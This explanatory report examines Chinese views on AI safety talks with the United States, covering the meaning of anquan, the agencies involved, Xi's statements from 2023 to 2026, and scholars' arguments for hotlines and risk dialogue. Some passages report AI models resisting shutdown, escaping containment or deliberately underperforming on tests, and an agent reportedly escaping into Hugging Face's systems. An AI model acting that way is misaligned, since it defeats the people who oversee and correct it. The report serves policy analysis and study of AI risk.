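# The debate in China over talking to the United States about AI safety

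## Background: the question, the people and the words

Since November 2023, Chinese and American leaders and officials have met several times to discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence. People in China disagree about whether these meetings serve China's interests. Some scholars, scientists and officials want a narrow dialogue about dangers both countries face. Others see American talk of safety as a cover for holding China back, consider falling behind the worse danger, or would rather discuss the subject at the United Nations.

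They all start from the awkward fact that the government China would be talking to restricts what China can buy. In October 2022 the United States limited sales to China of the advanced chips that developers use to train large AI models. The term "chip controls" covers these rules and the limits on selling China the machines that make such chips. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, judged the early effect modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia, the American chipmaker, designed new ones that complied with the rules. In late 2022, however, the controls looked like a threat to the industry's existence. In 2026 the restrictions extended to AI models. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of how both governments handle AI, Washington used export rules to bar foreign nationals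 from Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic.

A Chinese participant therefore has to decide whether to discuss the dangers of a technology with a rival that limits China's access to it. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a May 2026 newsletter essay by a participant in unofficial talks, reports that many Chinese policy analysts find it hard to believe a government that keeps tightening the chip controls wants mutual security. They suspect that it wants to constrain China's rise.

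Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Which models qualify changes with every major release, and the two governments started their 2026 talks without an agreed way to identify them. An American executive order of June 2026 relies on a classified test of hacking ability. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected the two sides to try to settle what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Loss of control means an AI system acts in ways its developers and users can no longer direct or stop. The Americans whom Geopolitechs heard in unofficial talks worry about models that learn to deceive people or, once they have tools and memory, start using resources on their own.

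Diplomats also classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 is between governments, Track 1.5 mixes officials with outside experts, and Track 2 excludes serving officials. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing is a main Chinese host of Track 2 talks on AI. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) dates the center's dialogue with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, to October 2019. Track 2 participants can't commit a government to anything, so they can use the talks to try out ideas. Geopolitechs reports hearing Americans suggest that both countries build a hardcoded off switch into frontier AI systems.

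### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" (preventing accidents and unintended harm) and "security" (protecting the state and public order), so anyone translating it into English has to choose between them.

When Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called on the two countries to 防范人工智能安全风险, literally "guard against artificial intelligence *anquan* risks", according to 杨 and 王's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026). Xinhua's English report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has "safety risks", while EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) has "AI security risks". To an English reader, "safety" suggests accidents and runaway machines, while "security" suggests hackers and spies. Xi went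 on to say that AI must always stay under human control, which makes safety the likelier meaning, though the grammar allows both.

The people who write China's rules and those who translate them don't always choose the same English word. In 2023 TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, drafted a standard for chatbots and similar services with an English title that began "Basic security requirements". Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published it as TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), because they thought the drafters mainly had accidents and unforeseen problems in mind.

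That reading fits much of the text, but it can mislead, because *anquan* can mean the political security of the Chinese Communist Party, as it does in the standards that regulators issued in 2025. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, examined these standards. They require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and they list violations of "core socialist values" first. One set of sample questions, which a body involved in the drafting helped to write, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

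The same word also covers the dangers that worry American researchers. TC260 helped to write a second document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. Its September 2025 version lists loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as Asia Society notes. A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* could therefore mean censorship, loss of control or something else. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, warned that the ambiguity often makes it unclear which extreme risks a speaker has in mind.

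Leading Chinese AI companies signed a pledge in December 2024 that analysts have interpreted in very different ways. Its Chinese title uses *anquan* where the English version has "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of Carnegie saw the pledge as a surprising consensus with Western developers on guarding against catastrophe. The China Media Project replied that 10 of the 17 signatories had also contributed to the 2025 standards, and so probably understood it in the Party's sense. That overlap is good evidence that the companies knew the political meaning, but they may have had another meaning in mind as well.

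The confusion carries over into meetings. In the Track 2 sessions that Geopolitechs describes, the Chinese and American participants both called their subject AI safety. The Chinese mostly wanted to talk about chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright in training data, while the Americans wanted to talk about catastrophic risks and loss of control.

### Who takes part, and whom they answer to

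Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, make the final decisions. Below Xi, no single leader runs AI policy. According to Asia Society, Xi has deliberately balanced the portfolios of senior figures. Cai Qi, in effect Xi's chief of staff, sits on the Party commission above the internet regulator. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology. Vice Premier He Lifeng handles trade negotiations with the United States, and the AI dialogue of 2026 grew out of those talks. 杨 and 王 listed Cai and He, but not Ding, among those present in Shenzhen.

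Five government bodies matter most for the talks.

| Body | Its work on AI | Its standing |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Represents China in international talks | Has little technical expertise and cannot direct the other four |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Funds research and shapes innovation policy | Led AI policy from 2017 to early 2020, then lost ground |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Sets industrial policy and technical standards | Gives Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing influence over computing infrastructure and hardware |
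| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans investment and computing infrastructure | Gained influence after 2022, when growth became the priority |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Regulates online content and algorithms, and registers AI services before launch | Has a director who is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department |

These bodies compete, and outsiders look for small signs of which has more influence. Singer and Sheehan, for example, treat the order in which agencies sign a regulation as a partial measure. The Cyberspace Administration signed the 2023 generative AI rules first, followed by the National Development and Reform Commission and then five other agencies. This competition means that the diplomat across the table from an American negotiator may have no power over the agencies that would have to carry out an agreement.

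Chinese diplomats rely on think tanks and universities for expertise. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Many leading figures at university centres, which look more independent, also hold or have held state appointments. Xue Lan, founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. The institute's honorary dean, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister. A professor with a state appointment can criticise a policy and still be among those who advise on it.

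Scientists answer to their laboratories and funders, and increasingly to two governments. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also has relevant expertise, but in 2025 the United States put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and Asia Society expects the listing to make its participation in talks awkward. The laboratory and the academy both belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The network does not test models itself, though several members do.

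Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba answer to their owners and to the regulator that registers their products. Singer and Sheehan count 238 generative AI services filed in 2024, up from 64 the year before. The editors of the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, and its sister paper, the *Global Times*, answer to the Party. Commercial commentators, who write for market-run outlets, newsletters and social media accounts, need an audience and, inside China, must stay within what the censors allow.

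### Government contacts, 2023 to 2026

Xi and President Joe Biden reached an understanding on AI in San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials held the first intergovernmental dialogue on the subject in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Official interest then cooled until Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a new dialogue, as Geopolitechs recounts in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met in New York on 20 September with AI on the agenda, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026)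 reports that the two leaders met for the third time that year in Shenzhen in November.

### How to read Chinese sources

A speech by Xi carries the most authority, but the public usually gets it as a readout, a government's own published summary of a meeting. Officials choose the wording of readouts carefully and repeat approved phrases for years, so analysts look for what has changed. After the Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025, the newsletter AI Safety in China compared the readout with Party texts from 2018 and 2024. It found the government's first use of the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" about AI, along with more specific language on monitoring and emergency response. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of expert comments, instead noted the session's emphasis on using AI across the economy. Both readings are sound, because officials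 can take a new phrase as permission to work on a subject without learning from it how to rank that subject against growth.

A commentary in a Party newspaper ranks lower, because it is good evidence of what editors want readers to think but weaker evidence of what the government will do or why the Americans acted as they did. In the summer of 2026, Asia Times found Chinese state media and commentators saying that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. This is useful evidence of the message to a domestic audience, but the claim about American motives needs support from American sources.

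Essays from think tanks and university centres can go further than either, because they bind nobody. One on the CISS website complained that China had yet to state publicly a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue, leaving the United States to shape much of the discussion. A ministry spokesperson would be unlikely to say that in public. The essay shows that a well-connected centre is willing to publish the criticism, but not whether anyone in government shares it. A signed opinion piece by a scholar or a commercial writer appears to represent only its author's views.

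People below the top leadership still deserve attention. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a Logogram newsletter essay on three prominent researchers, argues that experts help frame policy in China and that not all of it comes from Xi's pronouncements. The 2023 rules on generative AI support this view. Singer and Sheehan describe how Chinese scholars and companies objected to a strict draft, and how the final version reflected many of the scholars' suggestions.

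The language of a piece matters as much as rank. Pieces in English address foreigners, and they may differ from what the same institution publishes for readers at home. In a small example from Shenzhen, 杨 and 王 wrote in Xinhua's Chinese report that Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence" (超级智能), but the agency's English report left that sentence out. The White House had announced in September that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Yet in the Chinese report only Trump used the new term, while Xi used the ordinary word for AI (人工智能).

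Names also differ between English and Chinese. CnAISDA's English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its Chinese name, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) prints beside the English one, is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, roughly the "China AI Development and *Anquan* Research Network", which puts development first.

Party newspapers also write directly for foreigners. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an English article that the *People's Daily* website carried that November, opens with a foreign visitor to a Chinese internet conference saying that the two countries "absolutely need constructive cooperation". The choice to lead with this quotation, which may be accurate, is evidence of how the newspaper wants China to look abroad. Anyone who wants to know what Chinese readers hear about the talks needs the Chinese-language coverage.

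## What Party and state leaders have said about AI safety since 2023

China's top leaders rarely speak about AI safety at length, and several of their most authoritative statements are one sentence long. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's 24-member leadership, asked officials in general terms to prevent risks. In November 2026 Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Analysts disagree about how much the leadership's thinking changed along with its statements.

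### 2023 and 2024: from a general warning to a task for regulators

The Politburo addressed AI risk on 28 April 2023, at a meeting to review the economy five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence" (通用人工智能), a good environment for innovation, and attention to "preventing risks" (防范风险). A Politburo readout outranks anything a ministry issues, so officials could now treat AI risk as a legitimate subject. The Politburo didn't specify the risks, but the Cyberspace Administration had published strict draft rules on generative AI earlier that month, so many officials probably thought first of chatbots producing forbidden content.

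Chinese diplomats were more explicit abroad. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". These quotations come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. In October 2023 Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative included a line about keeping AI under human control. In November China, the United States and other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of possible "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models. These statements are good evidence of what Beijing was willing to say to foreigners, but they gave Chinese ministries no specific tasks to carry out.

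In July 2024, the Party's Third Plenum told officials to "establish an AI *anquan* supervision system" (建立人工智能安全监管制度). The official English version translates *anquan* as "safety." A plenum is a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee, which has about 200 voting members, and its decisions set work for the whole government. The requirement that the state build such a system was new.

That line appears in the chapter on national security, in a passage on public safety that also covers disaster relief, food and drugs, and it shares a sentence with cybersecurity. Its placement suggests that the decision treats AI as a possible source of accidents. The chapter on culture seems to treat AI as a matter of propaganda as well. It asks for better ways to develop and manage generative AI directly after an instruction to manage news and online opinion together.

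The Party also prepared a study guide to the decision for its officials. The Economist reported in August 2024 that the guide urged them to give up unrestrained growth that sacrifices safety and described AI as bearing on the fate of all humanity. This language is much stronger than the decision's. The guide doesn't make policy, but officials are expected to learn from it.

### 2025: brakes, and a session of the Politburo

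On 21 January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He compared AI to a car, which a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes are reliable. MIRI quotes him as warning in the same appearance that continued "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", a Chinese policy term for a large and obvious danger that people ignore. It also quotes him as saying that rules made under the United Nations could ensure that AI became "Ali Baba's treasure cave" and not "Pandora's Box".

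Nobody of Ding's rank had made the case for safety so vividly to a foreign audience. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, used the same image in May 2026, saying that one should check the brakes before setting off. Ding had presented brakes as something a driver needs in order to go fast, which makes safety a condition of speed, whereas Xie's version puts the check first, which could mean a delay. Neither of them said how strong the safeguards have to be or who should inspect them. An official who wants faster development can comfortably repeat Ding's line.

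Three months after Davos, Xi led a Politburo study session on AI. At these sessions an expert lectures and Xi then sets out the leadership's view, so his remarks carry more weight at home than a vice premier's speech abroad. The readout contains the phrase about unprecedented risks that the newsletter AI Safety in China highlighted. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response, so that AI would be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). This went further than in 2023, when the Politburo asked only for attention to risk.

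Most of the session was about developing AI, though. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), Xi called for self-reliance, for mobilising resources across the nation and for putting applications first. "Orderly" describes how the industry should grow. He discussed cooperation with other countries, particularly the Global South, but did not mention the United States as a partner.

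In October 2025 the Central Committee issued guidelines for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. The national legislature adopted the plan in March 2026. In the guidelines, the Committee told officials to seize the "commanding heights" (制高点) of AI's industrial uses and, in the next sentence, to strengthen AI governance through laws, policies, standards for use and ethical rules. It also listed AI among the new fields in which China must build up its national security capabilities, next to data, biology, nuclear matters and outer space. The list was the more significant addition for AI safety, because it put AI alongside technologies that the state already treats as potentially disastrous. But a national security capability in AI could mean strength in AI just as well as protection from it.

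Miao Wei, a former industry minister, made a fuller argument for the plan in the *People's Daily* while the legislature was in session. Miao described AI development as a competition between companies and between countries, according to the translation in Tracking People's Daily's *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026). Most of the article is about China's strengths in open models, computing, data and electricity. Risks come at the end, and much of that discussion is about jobs. Because Miao is no longer a minister, the article is an informed interpretation of the leadership's priorities rather than an instruction.

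### 2026: Xi names loss of control

Chinese leaders treated Washington as a partner on AI when Xi met Biden in 2023 and 2024, and the foreign ministry did so again after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the countries "two leading AI powers" that needed to work together on both development and governance. Ministry spokespeople are low-ranking officials, but they speak from approved text.

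On 17 July Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with the longest public statement on AI governance in this series. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) made four proposals, the first on innovation and growth. In the second, on risk, he asked countries to build systems of law, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to prevent abuse and to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Most of this came from the April 2025 study session, where it had applied only to China.

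Near the end, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" (防范失控), which was new. The Chinese sentence uses a "the more this, the more that" pattern to say that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve those measures. Speed is therefore itself a reason for more control. The official English ("With AI advancing at a staggering speed, we must ...") keeps this connection but loosens it.

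The translators also changed a sentence about priorities. In Chinese, Xi said that China "always gives equal weight to development and *anquan*" (始终坚持发展和安全并重). The English version says that China lays "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", so foreign readers don't see that Xi gave development equal weight. Xi then compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Zhang Jun had also used the image of a horse in 2023, but a runaway one.

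The Shanghai speech mentions the United States only as the place where researchers coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1956. But its paragraph on risk ends with a call to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is Beijing's usual complaint about American restrictions. MIRI quotes that paragraph but stops one sentence before the complaint. Fortune (2026) quotes an attendee who took the speech as a signal that China could be a reliable partner for the Global South and would not let America monopolise the technology. Much of the speech was a bid for international leadership, which someone who reads only the lines about control could easily miss.

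Xi was friendlier at the White House on 24 September. At the welcoming ceremony, he said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to "develop AI well and control it well" (发展好、管控好人工智能), according to the *People's Daily*. In the talks that followed, he said the two sides should exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and jointly prevent its misuse. Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) translates another of his remarks as saying that the two countries have "even more reasons to cooperate". In Xinhua's Chinese readout, the remark is a little cooler: the two sides compete and, even more, can cooperate (双方有竞争，更可以合作). Xi added that they should not guard against each other, which a Chinese reader could take as a reference to the chip controls.

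When the two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi reduced his message on AI to one sentence, saying that China and the United States should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI *anquan* risks, and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", in Xinhua's English. He left out AI's benefits and its service to human progress, both of which he had mentioned in September. The Shenzhen sentence is the clearest statement in the series that AI risk is a shared Chinese and American problem.

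It was also a small part of the meeting. In the Chinese report by 杨 and 王, the sentence comes last in a long paragraph, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, migrants and telephone fraud. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that the day before, Xi had described AI to business leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit as a source of growth, saying that large models had "emerged in large numbers" and that many innovations had "reached millions of households". Xi chose the theme to suit the listener. Trump was not asking for more regulation. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts Xi's call for human control with Trump's warning that rules could hamper innovation.

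### How the standards committee filled in the detail

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, turns leaders' general phrases into lists of risks and countermeasures that engineers can use. It released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration guided the work, and the drafters included research institutes, companies and the administration's own data and technology centre. The framework is official guidance that ranks far below a plenum decision, and companies don't break the law by ignoring it.

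TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) shows how quickly lower-level bodies take up a speech by Xi. Its preface opens with a passage copied almost word for word from his Shanghai address two months earlier, and says the framework seeks answers to the four "questions of the times" he posed there. The framework then goes well beyond Xi, saying that AI is already showing signs of speeding up its own progress through "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to make better AI systems. In the official English quoted by MIRI, it says that whether the pace and direction of the technology will outrun human foresight and control "demands attention and vigilance".

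The body of the framework covers models that disobey or deceive. MIRI notes that TC260 lists both as risks and mentions industry reports of models that resisted being shut down, broke out of the environments meant to contain them, or deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Western researchers who study loss of control worry about these behaviours. Nobody in the Politburo has mentioned them in a published statement, but a Chinese negotiator who wanted to raise them could now cite a Chinese document.

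The phrase "preventing loss of control" may have passed from China's technical experts to its leaders. TC260 used it in the September 2025 version, ten months before Xi did. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treated that version as a statement of what China's technical experts and policy advisers believed, and found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The order of events doesn't prove that Xi got the idea from experts, since his speechwriters could have taken it from Chinese diplomats, who had been talking about AI beyond human control since 2023.

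The framework also promotes development, which it says should have equal weight with *anquan*. In the same sentence, it calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing risk the "starting point and end goal" (出发点和落脚点). An official could quote that sentence to argue for either growth or risk prevention.

CCTV News gave television viewers a milder version. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), officials and experts discussed contaminated training data, hidden flaws in open-source components and the need for regular professional testing of safeguards. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside testers verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Li also praised regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision, for leaving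 room to make mistakes and correct them. Neither the CCTV report nor Xinhua's announcement mentions self-improving or deceptive models, which suggests that the leadership was not trying to alarm the public about losing control of AI.

### What changes in the wording, and what stays the same

The table compares the main statements on three points. The row for the Five-Year Plan uses the Central Committee's guidelines of October 2025.

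| Statement | Development and safety | Loss of control | United States as partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo, April 2023 | Development first, then risk | Not named | No |
| Third Plenum, July 2024 | Separate passages for industry and for *anquan* | Not named | No |
| Ding at Davos, January 2025 | Brakes make speed possible | Implied by the brakes | No, prefers the United Nations |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | "Healthy and orderly" development | AI must be "controllable" | No |
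| 15th Five-Year Plan guidelines | Industrial uses first, then governance | Not named | No |
| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | Development first in the list, "equal weight" in the text | Named | No |
| TC260, September 2026 | "Equal weight", with development the "first priority" | Named, with examples | No |
| Xi at the White House, September 2026 | "Develop well" and "control well" | Human control | Yes |
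| Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026 | Only risk and control | Human control | Yes |

Leaders' statements nearly always put development first. The exception is the one from Shenzhen, but it is a one-sentence summary of a conversation, which is weak evidence that the ranking has changed. The treatment of control has changed more. Early texts did not mention it, later ones included it only as an adjective, and then Xi asked governments to take measures on it. This change appears in texts for both domestic and foreign readers.

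The entries in the last column mostly depend on the occasion. Xi names the United States as a partner when an American president is present, and speaks of all countries, or of the Global South, when addressing a world conference. Premier Li Qiang did the same in 2025 when he proposed a global framework. The Shenzhen meeting came four months after the Shanghai speech, and its text does not withdraw the speech's complaint about overstretching the concept of national security. The meeting therefore does not show that Beijing now prefers to deal only with Washington.

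### Has the leadership come to take catastrophe seriously?

MIRI thinks the Chinese government has shown a consistent willingness to engage on global AI governance, and its memo presents official statements alongside Chinese scientists' warnings about human extinction. The best support for this view is that the official texts have become more specific. Officials who only wanted to sound responsible could have kept repeating "preventing risks". Instead, the leadership asked for monitoring and emergency response, Xi adopted the term "loss of control", and a committee under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance wrote about models that resist shutdown. Concerns such as a machine cheating on its safety tests have little to do with censorship. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing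 for some of the risks that Anthropic researchers were warning about that month.

Other observers think safety in these texts mostly means political control and orderly growth. David Cowhig, who translates Chinese political writing, calls talk of an AI doomsday a distraction. In *Preventing AI Doomsday?* (2026), he presents Chinese leaders as wondering how AI might help build a China guided by Xi Jinping Thought, and he links to a piece on keeping training data ideologically pure. The plenum's line on generative AI and online opinion supports this reading, as does the role of the Cyberspace Administration, which has ties to the propaganda department. Even Sheehan and Singer, who found real concern about loss of control, described the Party's focus on information content as "unwavering".

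The case for "orderly growth" is easier to make because Chinese institutions make it themselves. In January 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, wrote that industry can develop sustainably only when a "safety core" (安全内核) sits inside the "development flywheel" (发展飞轮). Like Ding's argument about brakes, this presents safety as a way to keep development going, with no proposal to stop it.

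The two readings are partly compatible. A ruling party that insists on controlling newspapers, companies and the army has its own reasons to fear AI that nobody controls, and it can hold that fear while also censoring chatbots. The readings differ over what the leaders would give up for safety. If the leaders thought catastrophe likely, one would expect them to name a capability that companies must not build, or a test result that would halt development. They have done neither in their statements since 2023. Xi has asked for better measures as AI speeds up, but he has not publicly asked anyone to slow down.

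CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) concludes that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as "a powerful but governable technology". That description fits the texts better than alarm or indifference. It would also explain why Xi can ask Washington to help keep AI under human control while telling Chinese industry to press ahead with it. Leaders who believe the danger is manageable have much more reason to discuss tests, warnings and emergency contacts than a pause.

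## The case for risk dialogue with the United States

The Chinese scholars who argue hardest for talks with Washington expect the two countries to remain rivals. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, thinks a sweeping agreement on AI is unrealistic and would settle for technical exchanges and a way to report accidents, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) in the newsletter AI Safety in China. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai doubts that the United States will loosen its control over chips and advanced models. Both still want the governments to cooperate on a few dangers while competing over most other things.

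Advocates give five main reasons for this. Some of the reasons depend on trust between the governments much more than others.

### Dangers that neither country can handle alone

The broadest argument for dialogue is that AI can cause harm across borders. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) names cyber operations, biological research, autonomous weapons and disinformation as fields where problems in one country can spread to others. A government that regulates only its own companies leaves its people exposed to risks from foreign ones, so it has a reason to care how its rival manages AI.

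Xiao gives an example in a second essay, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), written for the American magazine *Foreign Policy*, according to CISS's Chinese translation. During a test, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. Xiao sees this as evidence for international cooperation. But anyone can download an open-source model, so the people who contained the agent didn't need Beijing's help. The incident is good evidence that failures spread, but it only weakly supports the claim that governments have to talk about them.

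Misuse by criminals and terrorists is a more definite problem for the governments to work on. In *Shared safety responsibility*, an article for the state-run *China Daily*, Cai (2026) borrows the phrase "small, malign actors" from the American columnist Thomas Friedman, who warned that AI could give them destructive powers that only states used to have. Such groups could disrupt critical infrastructure or cheaply spread false information in either country. Xiao calls this the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. She suggests that the governments name kinds of infrastructure to protect, explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activity, make their labels for AI-generated content compatible, and cooperate against fraud.

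American officials have a similar aim. In May 2026 Bessent said the talks would try to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, AI Safety in China reports. But the two sides may disagree about how to do this. One obvious way to keep a powerful model from terrorists is not to publish it, and Chinese companies publish many of theirs. Jiang Tianjiao, a Fudan researcher, attended meetings around the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. In *AI Side Events at the Munich Security Conference*, Jiang (2026) describes European and American scholars as particularly worried about open-source models, and concedes that some Chinese developers had released models without publishing safety evaluations, which was a handicap in these debates. Cai doesn't want governments to use AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models. A Chinese negotiator could share Washington's fear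 of terrorists and still object to extra security reviews of open models, which Xiao notes American officials have considered.

### An accident that looks like an attack

Xiao also worries that a government could mistake an AI malfunction for an attack. Suppose an AI system that defends one country's networks misreads ordinary traffic and disables computers in the other country. The second government has little time to respond and can't inspect the system. Because it already distrusts its rival, it assumes the damage was deliberate and retaliates. Xiao thinks a false warning, a misclassification or an unintended cyber operation could each lead to retaliation in this way. As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, she expects governments to find it harder to tell a malfunction from an attack.

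This argument depends less on goodwill between the two governments than the others do, because even a government that expects nothing good from its rival wants to avoid a war caused by a software fault.

In a June 2026 collection from CISS, Dong Ting, a fellow there, applies the same reasoning to fake videos. Someone can make a convincing video in minutes, while experts need days or weeks to prove it's fake. When trust is low, people assume the worst about anything unclear, so officials may protest and the public may be furious before anyone knows the facts. Dong proposes adding an arrangement to existing crisis channels to give the two governments a few hours to consult before they respond.

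Dong's model is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Dong says, the Americans took close to twelve hours to receive and decode one message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 and the India-Pakistan war of 1971. Dong concedes that the hotline resolved no fundamental dispute, but credits it with giving leaders extra hours before they made irreversible decisions.

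Qi Haotian, who teaches international security at Peking University, gives the most practical account of what an AI hotline would do. In the same CISS collection, Qi advises the people on the line to find out whether a dangerous anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", rather than solve the crisis or settle who is to blame. A standard message would give the time of the incident, the sector affected, how confident the sender was about the cause, any signs of fakery, and the containment steps taken. Xiao would start more modestly, with named contact points in the relevant agencies. Her essay appeared on 3 September 2026, and the two governments agreed on an incident channel later that month.

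Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue of Tongji University in Shanghai also want a hotline, along with agreed limits on deepfakes, autonomous weapons and AI-assisted attacks. But in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition* (2025), a Chinese-language journal article, they warn that older tools for managing crises, including hotlines, work less well with AI because its behaviour is hard to interpret and responsibility is hard to assign. Even an honest official might be unable to explain why a system had acted as it did.

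It is also unclear who should answer a hotline call. Jiang left Munich with basic questions unanswered, including who should lead the response, whom they should tell, and how quickly. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", since the people who understand frontier systems mostly work in companies and universities, while officials have the authority to handle a national crisis. Without good links between the two groups, a hotline could connect two officials, neither of whom knows what went wrong.

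### The two leading powers and their relationship

Concern about cross-border harm could justify talks among any number of countries, but advocates argue for talks with the United States in particular because of the two countries' AI capabilities. Cai cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025 and 35 from Chinese ones.

Researchers at the think tank CICIR made the most ambitious version of this argument in an essay of 13 May 2026, the day Trump's visit to Beijing began. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, they wanted the two countries to build "constructive strategic stability" and listed AI among the areas that needed it. They pointed to Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of how fast general-purpose AI was advancing, and warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial, informational and social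 crises. They concluded that only China and the United States had the capacity, resources and convening power to lead other countries towards an effective system of rules.

*AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) comes closer than the May essay to treating Mythos, a powerful American model, mainly as a threat. Li Yan, who directs the office of the president at CICIR, an institute with ties to state security, notes that Mythos can find and exploit software flaws by itself, and thinks such breakthroughs may intensify geopolitical competition. The May essay discusses the same model and concludes that the two governments should cooperate. Both reactions are reasonable, and an official could easily have both.

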